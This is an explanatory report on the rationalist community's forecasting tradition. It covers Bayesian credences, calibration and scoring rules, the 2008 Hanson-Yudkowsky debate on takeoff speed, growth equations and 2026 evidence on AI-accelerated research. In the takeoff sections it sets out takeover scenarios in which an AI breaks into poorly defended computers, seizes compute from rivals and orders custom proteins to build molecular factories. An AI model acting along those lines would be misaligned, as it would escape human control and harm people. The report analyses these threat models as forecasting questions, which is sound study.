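# The rationalist community's forecasting tradition and its influence on public commentary about AI risk

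## Who the rationalists are and how they use probability

The rationalists are a community that formed in the 2000s around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, and later around Slate Star Codex, which its author has since relaunched as Astral Codex Ten. They have no connection with the philosophical rationalism of Descartes, and most of them are empiricists. They want to reason better, by which they mean holding beliefs that match the world and making decisions that serve their aims. To do this, they express uncertainty as numerical probabilities, and tend to say "15%" where most people would say "unlikely".

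Many rationalists live in or near San Francisco, and they have always focused much of their attention on artificial intelligence. They worry particularly about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. They were estimating the probability of such outcomes years before most AI researchers or journalists discussed the risk.

### From a mailing list to a movement

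The rationalist community grew out of the Extropians, a 1990s circle of transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to extend human life and abilities. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote in *The Extropian Creed* (2000) that they wanted to advance every kind of technology as fast as possible and get rid of governments along the way. They talked on an email list. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, which announces a searchable archive of it, reports about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years.

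Three of those authors are central to this report. Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who has long wanted people to bet on their beliefs. The Observer's *The Tomorrow People* (1995) described his plan for a market in "ideas futures". Nick Bostrom is a philosopher who spent many years at Oxford. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the dangers of advanced AI to a wide readership. Eliezer Yudkowsky is a self-taught writer on AI and the nearest thing the community has to a founder.

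Yudkowsky thought that most people cannot think coherently about technologies too many "shock levels" beyond the ones they know, so he started a separate mailing list, SL4 (for "Shock Level 4"), to discuss the most shocking ones. The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first email to February 2000. According to *My recollection of how this all got started*, a memoir by an early member, the main topic was whether a machine with general, human-like intelligence would be safe or dangerous by default, and Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous. In July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that at first aimed to speed up the arrival of AI but turned to the risks within a few years. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

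The interest in probability grew out of the interest in AI. According to LessWrong's own *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky grew frustrated with how people on SL4 reasoned, tried to teach them Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence), failed, and withdrew to work on AI safety directly. When that went more slowly than he had hoped, he decided to teach the reasoning skills first so that other people could join the work. The memoirist, one of the pupils in the failed lessons, recalls that his inability to do a simple calculation annoyed Yudkowsky so much that Yudkowsky wrote a guide to the theorem. This history matters when reading the community's forecasts because the man who taught it to think in probabilities already had a firm view about AI and taught partly to recruit people to work on AI safety.

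Overcoming Bias opened in November 2006 as a group blog on how to hold truer beliefs despite overconfidence and wishful thinking. Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of it, and an early list of 21 contributors also includes Bostrom. Yudkowsky posted almost daily, and in early 2009 he moved his essays, known as the Sequences, to a new site, LessWrong, where anyone could post and vote. He also serialised a long Harry Potter story from 2010 to 2015, and a quarter of the 1,636 LessWrong readers surveyed in 2013 had found the site through it. The Center for Applied Rationality, which took that name in 2012, began teaching the same habits of reasoning in workshops.

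By then LessWrong's best writers were starting to leave for their own blogs. The most important was Scott Alexander, the pen name of an American psychiatrist, who launched Slate Star Codex in February 2013. He writes about medicine and politics as well as AI, for a far broader audience than Yudkowsky does. LessWrong itself almost became inactive. *A brief history of LessWrong* describes a steady decline in 2015 and 2016 and a relaunch in 2017 by a team under Oliver Habryka, after which activity recovered.

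The rationalist community overlaps with two other movements and is easily confused with them. One is effective altruism, which uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Only a minority of LessWrong users considered themselves effective altruists, 30% according to Alexander's *Five Years and One Week of Less Wrong* (2014) and about 22% in a 2016 survey of 3,060 users. Influence ran in both directions. In a 2014 survey, 31% of effective altruists had first heard of their movement through LessWrong, though by 2020 only 8% had. Alexander says the founders of several early charity organisations were already committed to the cause when they came to LessWrong. Some newer effective altruists dismiss rationalist material as "weird or unimportant", according to *Read the Sequences*, a post urging them to read Yudkowsky.

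Transhumanism is more of an inheritance from an earlier group, the Extropians. Their founder, Max More, commented at Roots of Progress, a newsletter about the history of progress, that most present-day transhumanism grew out of the group, and he named Bostrom and Yudkowsky among its participants. But a person can accept everything below about probability without sharing the transhumanist wish for a much longer life. Evans (2023), in *Extropia's Children Redux*, traces this lineage to cult-like groups and anti-democratic politics as well as to the AI risk debate.

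### Credences and how evidence changes them

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Bayesians, including the rationalists, treat a probability as a measure of how sure a person is, given what he or she knows. This lets them put a number on something that has never happened, such as the arrival of a machine more capable than any human. On one traditional view, frequentism, a probability is instead how often something happens over many repetitions. A frequentist would therefore say that "There is a 10% chance of nuclear war this century" has no meaning, because the century cannot be repeated.

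The probabilities they assign to the possible outcomes of an event must add up to 100%. In *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, an essay that set much of the community's practice, Yudkowsky compares probability to a fixed lump of clay that a forecaster has to spread over the outcomes, so putting more on one means taking some from another.

Bayes' rule governs how the clay should move when evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds:

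posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false.

Suppose someone gives a claim a credence of 10%. In odds, that is 1 to 9, or one part for and nine parts against. They then learn of evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Multiplying the first number by three gives new odds of 3 to 9. Dividing the first number by the sum of both converts the odds back to a probability, 3 / (3 + 9) = 25%.

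So the claim is still probably false, even though the evidence favours it by three to one. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would bring the odds to 9 to 9, or 50%, and a third to 27 to 9, or 75%. Three news articles that repeat one press release are not independent, so they count as one piece of evidence.

The starting point matters as much as the evidence, so people who reason correctly from equally strong evidence can still disagree. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, uses a patient whose odds of being sick are 1 to 4 and a test that comes back positive for 90% of sick people and 30% of healthy ones. The likelihood ratio for a positive result is again three, but the posterior odds are 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. Somebody who started at odds of 1 to 99 would end at about 3%.

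None of this is peculiar to the rationalists. MIT OpenCourseWare teaches the same rule in its notes for a statistics course, using the example of a disease that affects 0.5% of people and a test that catches 99% of cases but gives a false alarm for 2% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has roughly a 20% chance of having the disease. Doctors can measure how common a disease is and how often a test errs, but for a claim like "AI will outstrip human control this century", the prior and the likelihood ratio are both somebody's judgement. Bayes' rule keeps those judgements consistent with one another, but they may still be wrong.

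### Calibration and scores

Forecasters' judgement has to be checked from outside, by comparing their probabilities with what happens. Calibration is how well the two match. About 70% of the claims to which a well-calibrated person gives a 70% probability come true. Yudkowsky insists on this meaning in his essay. People who say they are "98% certain" usually mean that they feel very sure, whereas a calibrated 98% means being wrong on about two in a hundred similar questions. Underconfidence is an error too. Someone who says 98% a thousand times and is wrong only five times should have said 99.5%.

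Calibration alone is easy to achieve, though, because anyone can be calibrated on yes-or-no questions by answering "50%" to all of them. Such a forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to tell the things that will happen from the things that won't. In Yudkowsky's example, two people answer ten questions. One says 50% every time and is perfectly calibrated. The other gives 90% to a favoured answer each time and gets eight right, which is somewhat overconfident. Yet the second person knew more, and gave the full set of correct answers a probability of about 0.4%, compared with about 0.1% for the first.

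A good scoring rule rewards both qualities. The most common is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). For yes-or-no questions, it is usually the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions, and lower is better. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, so closer to zero is better. The table shows both scores, using base-2 logarithms.

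| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not | Log score, event happens | Log score, event does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | −2.32 | −0.32 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.15 | −3.32 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −6.64 |

The two rules penalize extreme confidence differently. If a forecaster says 99% instead of 90% and the event doesn't happen, the Brier penalty is only 0.17 higher, and it can never exceed 1. The logarithmic penalty doubles, and it is infinite for a forecaster who said 100%.

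Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters get the best score they can expect by stating what they really believe. Plausible-looking rules often fail this test. Yudkowsky imagines a light that flashes red six times in ten, and blue and green twice each, with a player who splits a dollar of play money among the colours and wins whatever was on the right one. An honest split of 60, 20 and 20 cents earns 44 cents a round on average. Putting the whole dollar on red earns 60, so the rule pays players to exaggerate. Squaring the error removes the temptation. If an event's true frequency is f and the forecaster says p, the expected Brier score is

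f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p²

and a little calculus puts its lowest point exactly at p = f.

Yudkowsky prefers the logarithmic score because it gives the same total whether a forecaster predicts a chain of events one at a time or all together. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to green on the first flash, and 25% to blue on the second if the first is green. The joint probability is 15%, and the log scores for the two separate predictions add up to the log score for 15%. The Brier score uses squared errors, which don't add up this way. It is still more common in practice, and the psychologist Yates called it by far the most widely used measure of its kind.

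This is why a single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%, not one of 20%. Even when a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, events he gives a 20% chance happen one time in five. When one does happen, he gets a poor score, 0.64, and the event is some evidence against him. By Bayes' rule, it favours a rival who said 60% by three to one, which is the same modest evidence as in the worked example above.

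A series of forecasts is easier to judge than a single one. If a forecaster gives each of ten independent events a 20% chance, about two should happen. The chance that five or more happen is only about 3%, so that result would suggest the forecaster's probabilities were too low.

This protects honest forecasters from unfair blame, but it also protects vague ones. Someone who gives 20% to a dramatic AI event can claim some credit if it happens and lose very little if it doesn't. The usual remedy is to judge forecasters on a long record of many separate questions. Such a record is hard to build for AI because the questions are not independent, and one surprising advance can make dozens of forecasts right or wrong together. The number people most want to hear is p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It is also the hardest to score,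 because nobody would be alive to check the forecast after an extinction.

### Outside view, inside view, timeline and takeoff

With so little feedback, a lot depends on where a forecaster gets the starting number. Rationalists distinguish between the outside view, which is based on how similar past cases turned out, and the inside view, which is based on the particular causes in the case at hand. Someone planning a new kitchen takes the inside view if they add up the builder's tasks, and they might arrive at six weeks. To take the outside view, they would set the plan aside and find out how long their neighbours' kitchens took, which may well have been twelve weeks. In Bayesian terms, the outside view often supplies the prior, and the inside view supplies reasons to move away from it.

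The neighbours' kitchens are the reference class, the set of past cases used for comparison. Choosing a class is easy for kitchens, but people have proposed several for advanced AI, and they lead to very different forecasts. If the class is past predictions that human-level AI was a couple of decades off, the failed predictions of the 1950s and 1960s are a reason for doubt. If it is transformative technologies such as electricity, one should expect large changes spread over decades. If it is the arrival of a more capable species among less capable ones, the less capable have fared badly. Probability theory doesn't determine which class is right, so two people can both claim to be taking the outside view on AI and end up further apart than when they started.

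A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of ability. Strictly, it gives a probability for each of a range of dates, such as 10% by one year and 50% by a later one, but people often quote only the median. Much apparent disagreement about timelines arises because people are forecasting different levels of ability, such as a machine that can do most office work or one that can do everything better and more cheaply than any human.

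Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Forecasters describe it by its speed, which could be days or decades, and by how many actors take part, from a single project to the whole economy. A person can hold a long timeline and still expect a fast takeoff, or hold a short timeline and expect a slow one. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff on Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and MIRI published the exchange in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

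### What they borrowed and what they added

The rationalists invented very little of this toolkit. The distinction between inside and outside views comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose experiments also showed how far ordinary judgement departs from the rules of probability. In *My Bayesian Enlightenment* (2008), Yudkowsky describes finding their work through a web page made from someone's slides. He was so startled that he emailed the author to ask whether the experiments were real, and received a scan of a 1973 paper in reply.

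By Yudkowsky's account, the bigger influence was the physicist E. T. Jaynes, whose book *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* presents probability as the one consistent way to reason under uncertainty. Yudkowsky had thought of Bayes' rule as a useful tool, but after reading Jaynes he thought of it as a law. That helps explain a certain severity in the community's tone, because on this view someone who breaks the rule has made a mistake, not just reasoned in a different style.

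The third influence came later, from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran forecasting tournaments on world politics and scored the entrants. His work gave the community the idea of the superforecaster, a person with a top record in such tournaments, and good evidence that some people are better at forecasting than others.

In the comments under Alexander's retrospective, Yudkowsky guessed that about 60% of the ideas in the Sequences were standard in at least one academic field, that a determined reader could find another 25% elsewhere, and that 15% were original. He is not a neutral judge, but another commenter gave a similar estimate, crediting Kahneman with about 70% of the psychology. Some of the borrowed psychology has held up poorly. The Sequences came out just before many well-known findings failed to replicate, especially those about how stray words and images influence behaviour.

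The community did add a social norm of publicly attaching numbers to speculative claims. Weather forecasters and bookmakers had long given probabilities, but for events that happen often and settle quickly. Rationalists gave them for events that were decades away or might never happen, and came to expect one another to do the same. Alexander's list of what the community had learned starts with a more basic point: "You are not 100% certain of everything you believe". He recalled once reaching for this idea without a framework to express it.

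The norm helps people find disagreements that vague words hide. Two people who both call an AI catastrophe "a serious possibility" may discover that one means 2% and the other 60%. But Yudkowsky recognized early that a number can be precise without being accurate. His essay mocks Mr Spock of *Star Trek*, who gives the ship a 2.837% chance of survival in situations that it survives nine times out of ten. Such a figure is informative only if the speaker's earlier figures have held up, and when rationalists began giving odds on the future of AI, they had almost no earlier figures to show.

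## Argument from theory: the 2008 dispute over how fast AI would improve

Rationalists had no record of past forecasts to use, so they argued about AI from theory. The clearest example is the exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias in November and December 2008. Both expected thinking machines to transform the world. Yudkowsky thought a single machine might do it in days or weeks, while Hanson expected the change to come from the whole economy over some years. Nobody had yet seen a machine improve itself in any general way, so their conclusions depended almost entirely on which analogies and equations they trusted.

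### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea behind the dispute came from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing and was an early advocate of Bayesian methods. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

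Good's conclusion doesn't quite follow. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, the second designs one that is 5% better, the third 2.5%, and so on. Every machine improves on its designer, yet none gets more than about 21% better than the first. An explosion requires that the gains not shrink too quickly from one generation to the next, and Good gives no reason to think they won't. The philosopher David Chalmers later named the missing premise the "proportionality thesis": a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

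Good also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build such a machine in the twentieth century. SuperintelligenceRecord, a website that collects old predictions about AI, lists this forecast as a failure. That failure counts against his timeline but has no bearing on what would happen after the machine arrived.

### Yudkowsky's case for a fast takeoff

Yudkowsky tried to supply the missing premise, beginning with compound interest. In his post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a friend buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year and plans to spend the $500. After fifty years the friend has received $25,000 in interest and still owns $10,000. Had the friend reinvested each payment at the same rate, the holding would have grown to about $115,000. Yudkowsky thought human progress had so far been like the first plan in one respect, because people had reinvested their discoveries in better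 tools and better science but never in better brains. An AI that could rewrite its own thinking would use its discoveries to improve the mind that made them.

Yudkowsky set out most of the argument in the post *Hard Takeoff* (2008). Human brains have stayed roughly constant while producing roughly exponential growth in knowledge, so he inferred that the curve would change shape if the researchers themselves started to improve. Either each improvement would make the next one harder to find and progress would peter out, or each would make the next one easier and progress would run away, an outcome he called "FOOM". He thought progress at a speed people could follow was very unlikely, because it would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

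That still leaves open whether improvement would slow to a halt or keep accelerating. His main evidence that it would keep accelerating was human evolution. Humans have a brain about three times as large as a typical primate of their size would have, and natural selection produced it in about five million years without needing exponentially more effort for each step. Chimpanzees share most of their DNA with humans but have nothing like human technology. He took this as a weak hint that a few final changes to a mind can enormously increase what it can do.

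Yudkowsky then described several ways in which an AI could speed up suddenly. In one example, an AI runs on a thousand processors and improves so slowly that its planned changes will take fifty years. It then breaks into poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents more. If 10,000 times the computing power makes it only ten times faster, the planned changes take five years, and every later improvement also runs on the larger system. Neurons fire perhaps 100 times a second, whereas the processors of 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second, so he suspected that a well-designed AI running on "a midsize computer cluster" could out-think people. The biggest jump would come when the AI understood the theory of AI as well as human researchers do.

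Yudkowsky declined to put numbers on any of this, because small differences along the way would have large effects later. A commenter called Phil asked how he could then rule out a takeoff that lasted six months or more. Yudkowsky answered that these were different problems. One can see that an asteroid must pass through a small region of space to hit the Earth without knowing its exact path, and he thought progress at a human pace was an equally small target. This argument works only if one knows how wide the range of outcomes that count as human-paced is.

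### What the equations show

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, made the argument more formal. He identified the key quantity as the return on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much more thinking ability an AI gains by using the ability it already has to improve itself. He illustrated it with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The behaviour of Fermi's pile of uranium and graphite depended on the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. If that number is below one, the reaction dies out. In Fermi's pile it was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a few of the neutrons emerge late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

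Yudkowsky described three possible futures, each with a different level of returns. In the "fizzle", returns are well below one, and a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann achieve only a little more than one copy. In the "combustion", returns are slightly above one, and AI gradually speeds up an economy that was already growing exponentially. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson. In the "explosion", returns are far above one. The AI rewrites its software, acquires more computers, works out how proteins fold, emails laboratories to order custom proteins, and uses them to build molecular factories.

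An equation that economists use for the growth of knowledge makes the differences exact. Let I be an AI's ability, and suppose that

dI/dt = k·I^a

Here k sets the overall pace, and a is how strongly ability feeds back into further improvement. If a = 1, an AI that is twice as able improves twice as fast. If a = 2, it improves four times as fast. Collecting the I terms on one side and integrating gives, for any a except 1,

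I^(1−a) = I₀^(1−a) + (1−a)kt

where I₀ is the ability at the start. When a is between 0 and 1, the right-hand side rises steadily with time, and I is that quantity raised to the power 1/(1−a). Growth is therefore polynomial. With a = 0.5, for example, I grows as the square of time. When a = 1 the solution is the familiar exponential, I₀e^(kt). When a is greater than 1, the factor (1−a) is negative, so the right-hand side falls and reaches zero at

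t* = 1 / ((a−1)·k·I₀^(a−1))

The left-hand side is now I raised to a negative power, which can reach zero only if I is infinite. So the equation gives unlimited ability at a definite date.

The table shows four cases. Each starts with an ability of 1 and initially improves by 10% a year.

| a | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 20 years | Becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 4.0 | never |
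| 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 7.4 | never |
| 1.1 | 1.67 | 2.57 | 9.3 | in year 100 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 10.0 | – | in year 10 |

The table gives some support to Yudkowsky, since a modest change in the feedback can turn growth that doubles in five years into growth that becomes infinite in ten. It also weakens his claim that only a narrow range of values would produce progress at a human pace. With a = 1.1, the process is formally explosive, but for two decades it would look much like ordinary exponential growth. One commenter on the 2008 post similarly said that the growth rate can take any value and that the argument means little until somebody estimates it.

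People who have taken such curves literally have made poor predictions. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one, with *a* above 1, to the history of human population. They published the result in *Science* as "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", the date on which population would become infinite. Population growth began to slow within about a decade, and the date has now passed.

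### Hanson's case from economic history

Hanson argued from the history of economic growth. In a June 1998 post to the Extropians' mailing list, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he wrote that world output seemed to have grown in a series of distinct "modes", and that the next might double the economy in anywhere from one month to four years. The paper behind the post, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), uses 54 estimates of world output going back to two million BC. Each mode grows exponentially, and far faster than the one before.

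Hanson forecast the next growth mode by assuming that the next speed-up would resemble the earlier ones. In his preferred model, output doubled every 224,000 years under foraging, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry once industry is fully established. Farming was therefore about 246 times as fast as foraging, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. Dividing 6.3 years (329 weeks) by each of these factors gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next mode.

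Other versions give different results. A simpler model in the same paper adds the modes together and requires an extra mode between farming and industry. Hanson used rounder numbers in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum.

| Version | Doubling times, in years | Speed-up at each transition | Implied next doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred model | 224,000; 909; 6.3 | 246; 144 | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
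| Simple sum | 230,000; 860; 58; 15 | 267; 15; 4 | 3 weeks to 4 years |
| IEEE Spectrum | 250,000; 900; 15 | about 250; 60 | 3 weeks to 3 months |

In the magazine, Hanson wrote "a week to a month", which doesn't follow from the 15 years he gave there but roughly follows from the 6.3 years in his earlier paper.

So Hanson's analysis of the same history can suggest a doubling time of anywhere from about a week to four years. He tested his models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and predicting how much output would grow by 2000. The simple sum gave a factor of 35, very close to the true 37, but his preferred model gave only 22. The preferred model's dates for the next transition are even less precise, falling in 1976 or 1996 on one way of counting and between 2067 and 2120 on others.

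It isn't clear that history contains separate growth modes. Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0: 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. That could be one smoothly accelerating curve (the a > 1 case above), and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published an analysis along those lines. But the next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that was taking longer. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, someone who had built their own growth model wrote that the data are so bad that fancy mathematics may add little to verbal debate. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also leaves unclear how much weight these trends deserve.

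Hanson also had a cause in mind for faster growth. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes to wages, so human labour is what an economy most lacks. He expected engineers to scan human brains and run them as software, which would let companies copy trained workers as cheaply as they copy programs. Growth would then speed up enormously without an intelligence explosion, even if no machine was ever cleverer than a person.

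Hanson also thought that the gains would be spread widely. In the posts that he and Yudkowsky later collected, he asks whether anyone would invest in an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools, in secret, until it can take over most of the world's industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. It had the right ideas decades early, but its tools didn't make it especially productive, even at improving those tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s.

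Hanson argued that useful technology needs thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Rivals copy one another, staff and suppliers spread information, and common standards make copying easier. The first farmers and industrialists gained a much smaller lead over others than the first living things did, mainly, he thought, because more information leaked out. He expected that a company that made a breakthrough in AI would similarly have to buy from, sell to and learn from everyone else.

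Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had never improved Engelbart's brain, so the loop of self-improvement left out the most important part. He also doubted that many separate minds could match one large one, since four chimpanzees together have about as much brain as one human but can't do a human's work. And he argued that while many firms can share a good design, an AI that seizes a large share of the world's computers can keep them from its rivals.

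### Who chooses the reference class

By this stage the two were arguing about method. Hanson compared AI with farming and industry. Yudkowsky asked how Engelbart differed from the two earlier cases in which something really had taken over the world, and added that he didn't mean farming or industry. He seems to have meant the origin of life and the rise of the human brain. In Hanson's examples the newcomers grew fast but the gains spread, while in Yudkowsky's the winner took nearly everything. Each set has only two or three examples, and each man chose the set that matched the features of AI he already thought important.

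Yudkowsky argued for looking at causes instead of making comparisons. If Fermi had watched only the graph of neutrons, without knowing anything about uranium, he would have had no warning that a slightly larger pile would behave quite differently. In Yudkowsky's view, a past trend is a safe guide only while whatever produced it stays the same, and a mind that redesigns itself changes what produced the trend.

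This is a good argument for using a causal model if the model is good, as Fermi's was. Physicists had measured how neutrons behave, and he had calculated beforehand which layer of bricks would start the reaction. Yudkowsky admitted in 2013 that nobody had comparable knowledge of how hard it is to improve a mind. Hanson's title "Test Near, Apply Far" sums up the opposite rule, that a theory should be shown to work where there are data before anyone relies on it where there are none. When the debate came out as a book, a blogger on the economics site Econlib (2013) took Hanson's side more bluntly. The blogger preferred observation to imagination and was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all.

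Hanson's rule of distrusting untested theories seems the better one, but it supports his forecast less than he thought. His claim that economic history moves in modes, with speed-ups of similar size, is itself a theory with very few tests behind it. A careful Bayesian could start from Hanson's history and widen the range of outcomes because of Yudkowsky's mechanism, but neither could justify much confidence in a particular speed.

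### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, reframed the debate in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He accepted that AI would eventually improve very fast, but argued that somebody would build a slightly worse version of any powerful AI first. An AI that was merely good at improving itself would therefore change the economy before anyone built one that was brilliant at it. He also argued that with many companies looking for profitable improvements, few large gains would be left unexploited.

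He also answered the argument from chimpanzees. Evolution was selecting for survival and reproduction, and for most of its history technological ability was a side effect. When conditions began to reward that ability, many easy gains remained. AI companies try to make their systems useful from the start, so they should find such gains as they go.

Christiano also offered a testable definition of a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be the fastest growth in history. It is also compatible with the explosive equation above. If a = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, for example eight years, then four, two and one. That meets Christiano's definition, although the equation gives infinite output soon afterwards. The 2008 debate had often treated "explosive" and "sudden"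 as the same thing. His view also implies that problems come sooner, because in a gradual takeoff AI has large effects before the most powerful systems exist.

### The 2008 claims in late 2026

Yudkowsky's view of who would build powerful AI has held up worst. Hanson's *Foom Debate, Again* describes that view as one in which a cheap, unnoticed machine in a basement grows powerful enough to take over the world in something like a weekend. Some of the world's most heavily funded and closely watched companies built the leading systems of 2026, training them in huge data centres. Yudkowsky's guess that a well-designed AI could run on a midsize cluster may still be right, since today's designs may be very wasteful. But companies have had strong incentives to look for such a design, and nobody has found one.

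Hanson's view of the gap between projects has held up better. Several companies have models of similar ability, and ideas pass quickly between them. But Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, warns that self-improvement could turn a rival's lag of a few months into a much larger difference in ability, so a close race now is only modest evidence that the race will stay close.

Hanson was wrong about the technology. He thought the best chance of human-level AI within a century was to copy the brain, but today's systems are neural networks trained mostly on text and other data. Yudkowsky has said that deep learning advanced earlier and faster than in the scenario he had defended against Hanson. A commenter under *Hard Takeoff* came closer than either of them, guessing that an AI's working code would be fairly small and that the mind itself would be a vast collection of learned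 numbers. Rewriting the code would then bring limited gains, and the numbers would be very hard for anyone, including the AI, to understand.

The central question was how far AI would speed up AI research, and the evidence from autumn 2026 conflicts. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

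These statements may be compatible. In the article, the term covers any AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much less than Yudkowsky meant by it. And if each advance is harder to find than the last, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace.

Anthropic's figures look more like acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a report on the company by METR, a research group that measures AI abilities and studied it in November. According to the report, capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution probably accounted for most of the increase. Mowshowitz, a blogger with close ties to the rationalists, notes that this is months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario and thinks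 that full self-improvement could be less than a year away.

However, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether recent models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had just published. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Inventing such methods is close to the ability that Yudkowsky thought would set off the real FOOM, so he can say that his forecast hasn't yet faced its main test.

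His forecast of how AI would get there has been tested, and it did poorly. For several years AI has done a growing share of the research while people did the rest, and progress has neither stalled nor become too fast for people to follow. Phil, the commenter who had pressed him about the six months, expected something like this. He wrote that humans might do all the work of improving the AI for many years, and that the AI would depend on the human economy for some time after that. People still disagree about what comes next, and Naam (2026) takes the sceptical side in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*.

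### What theory can establish without data

Theory did make progress after 2008, and Ord's paper is a good example. The equation dI/dt = k·I^a treats improvement as continuous, as if an AI could use each tiny gain immediately. In practice, a lab has to design a system, train it and put it to work before that system can help build the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time", and proves that ability can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. In an old model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the next one year and the next six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If no cycle can take less than, say, a week, only eight fit into those four years, and ability stays finite however much each cycle adds.

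This finding required no experiment. It corrects an easy mistake to make with the simpler equation and shows what to measure. But even without an explosion, growth could still be alarmingly fast. Ord points out that if AI only made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress.

Theory can't supply the values. Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period can prove that an explosion is under way or rule one out unless one already knows the form of the equation, because the feedback may strengthen or weaken later. Whether progress is speeding up can also depend on the choice of scale. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the standard rating, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

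In 2008, Good's argument and the work built on it could justify taking an intelligence explosion seriously, but not near-certainty that one would or wouldn't happen. Yudkowsky's prediction, "AI go FOOM", had no date or probability, so nobody can give it a Brier score. Hanson's forecast had numbers, but they became less precise over time. In 2000 he expected the next growth mode within a century, with the economy's doubling time perhaps as short as two weeks. A later version, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, has it arriving "in the next few centuries", with the economy doubling every few months or faster.

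## Bets and prediction markets

Rationalists usually respond to a confident prediction that lacks a date or a probability by offering a bet. The two sides then have to agree on what would count as being wrong, and by when, and anyone who has exaggerated their confidence stands to lose money. Hanson recommended betting as a reform of science years before Overcoming Bias existed.

### Idea futures

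In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) complained that universities reward researchers for being popular and telling a good story, whether or not they are right. He wanted academics to "put up or shut up" by backing their claims with at least small bets. He cited a precedent from about 1651, when physicians shut out by the medical establishment challenged their rivals to a bet. Several hundred sick paupers would be divided between the two sides by lot, and the side with fewer funerals would win 300 florins.

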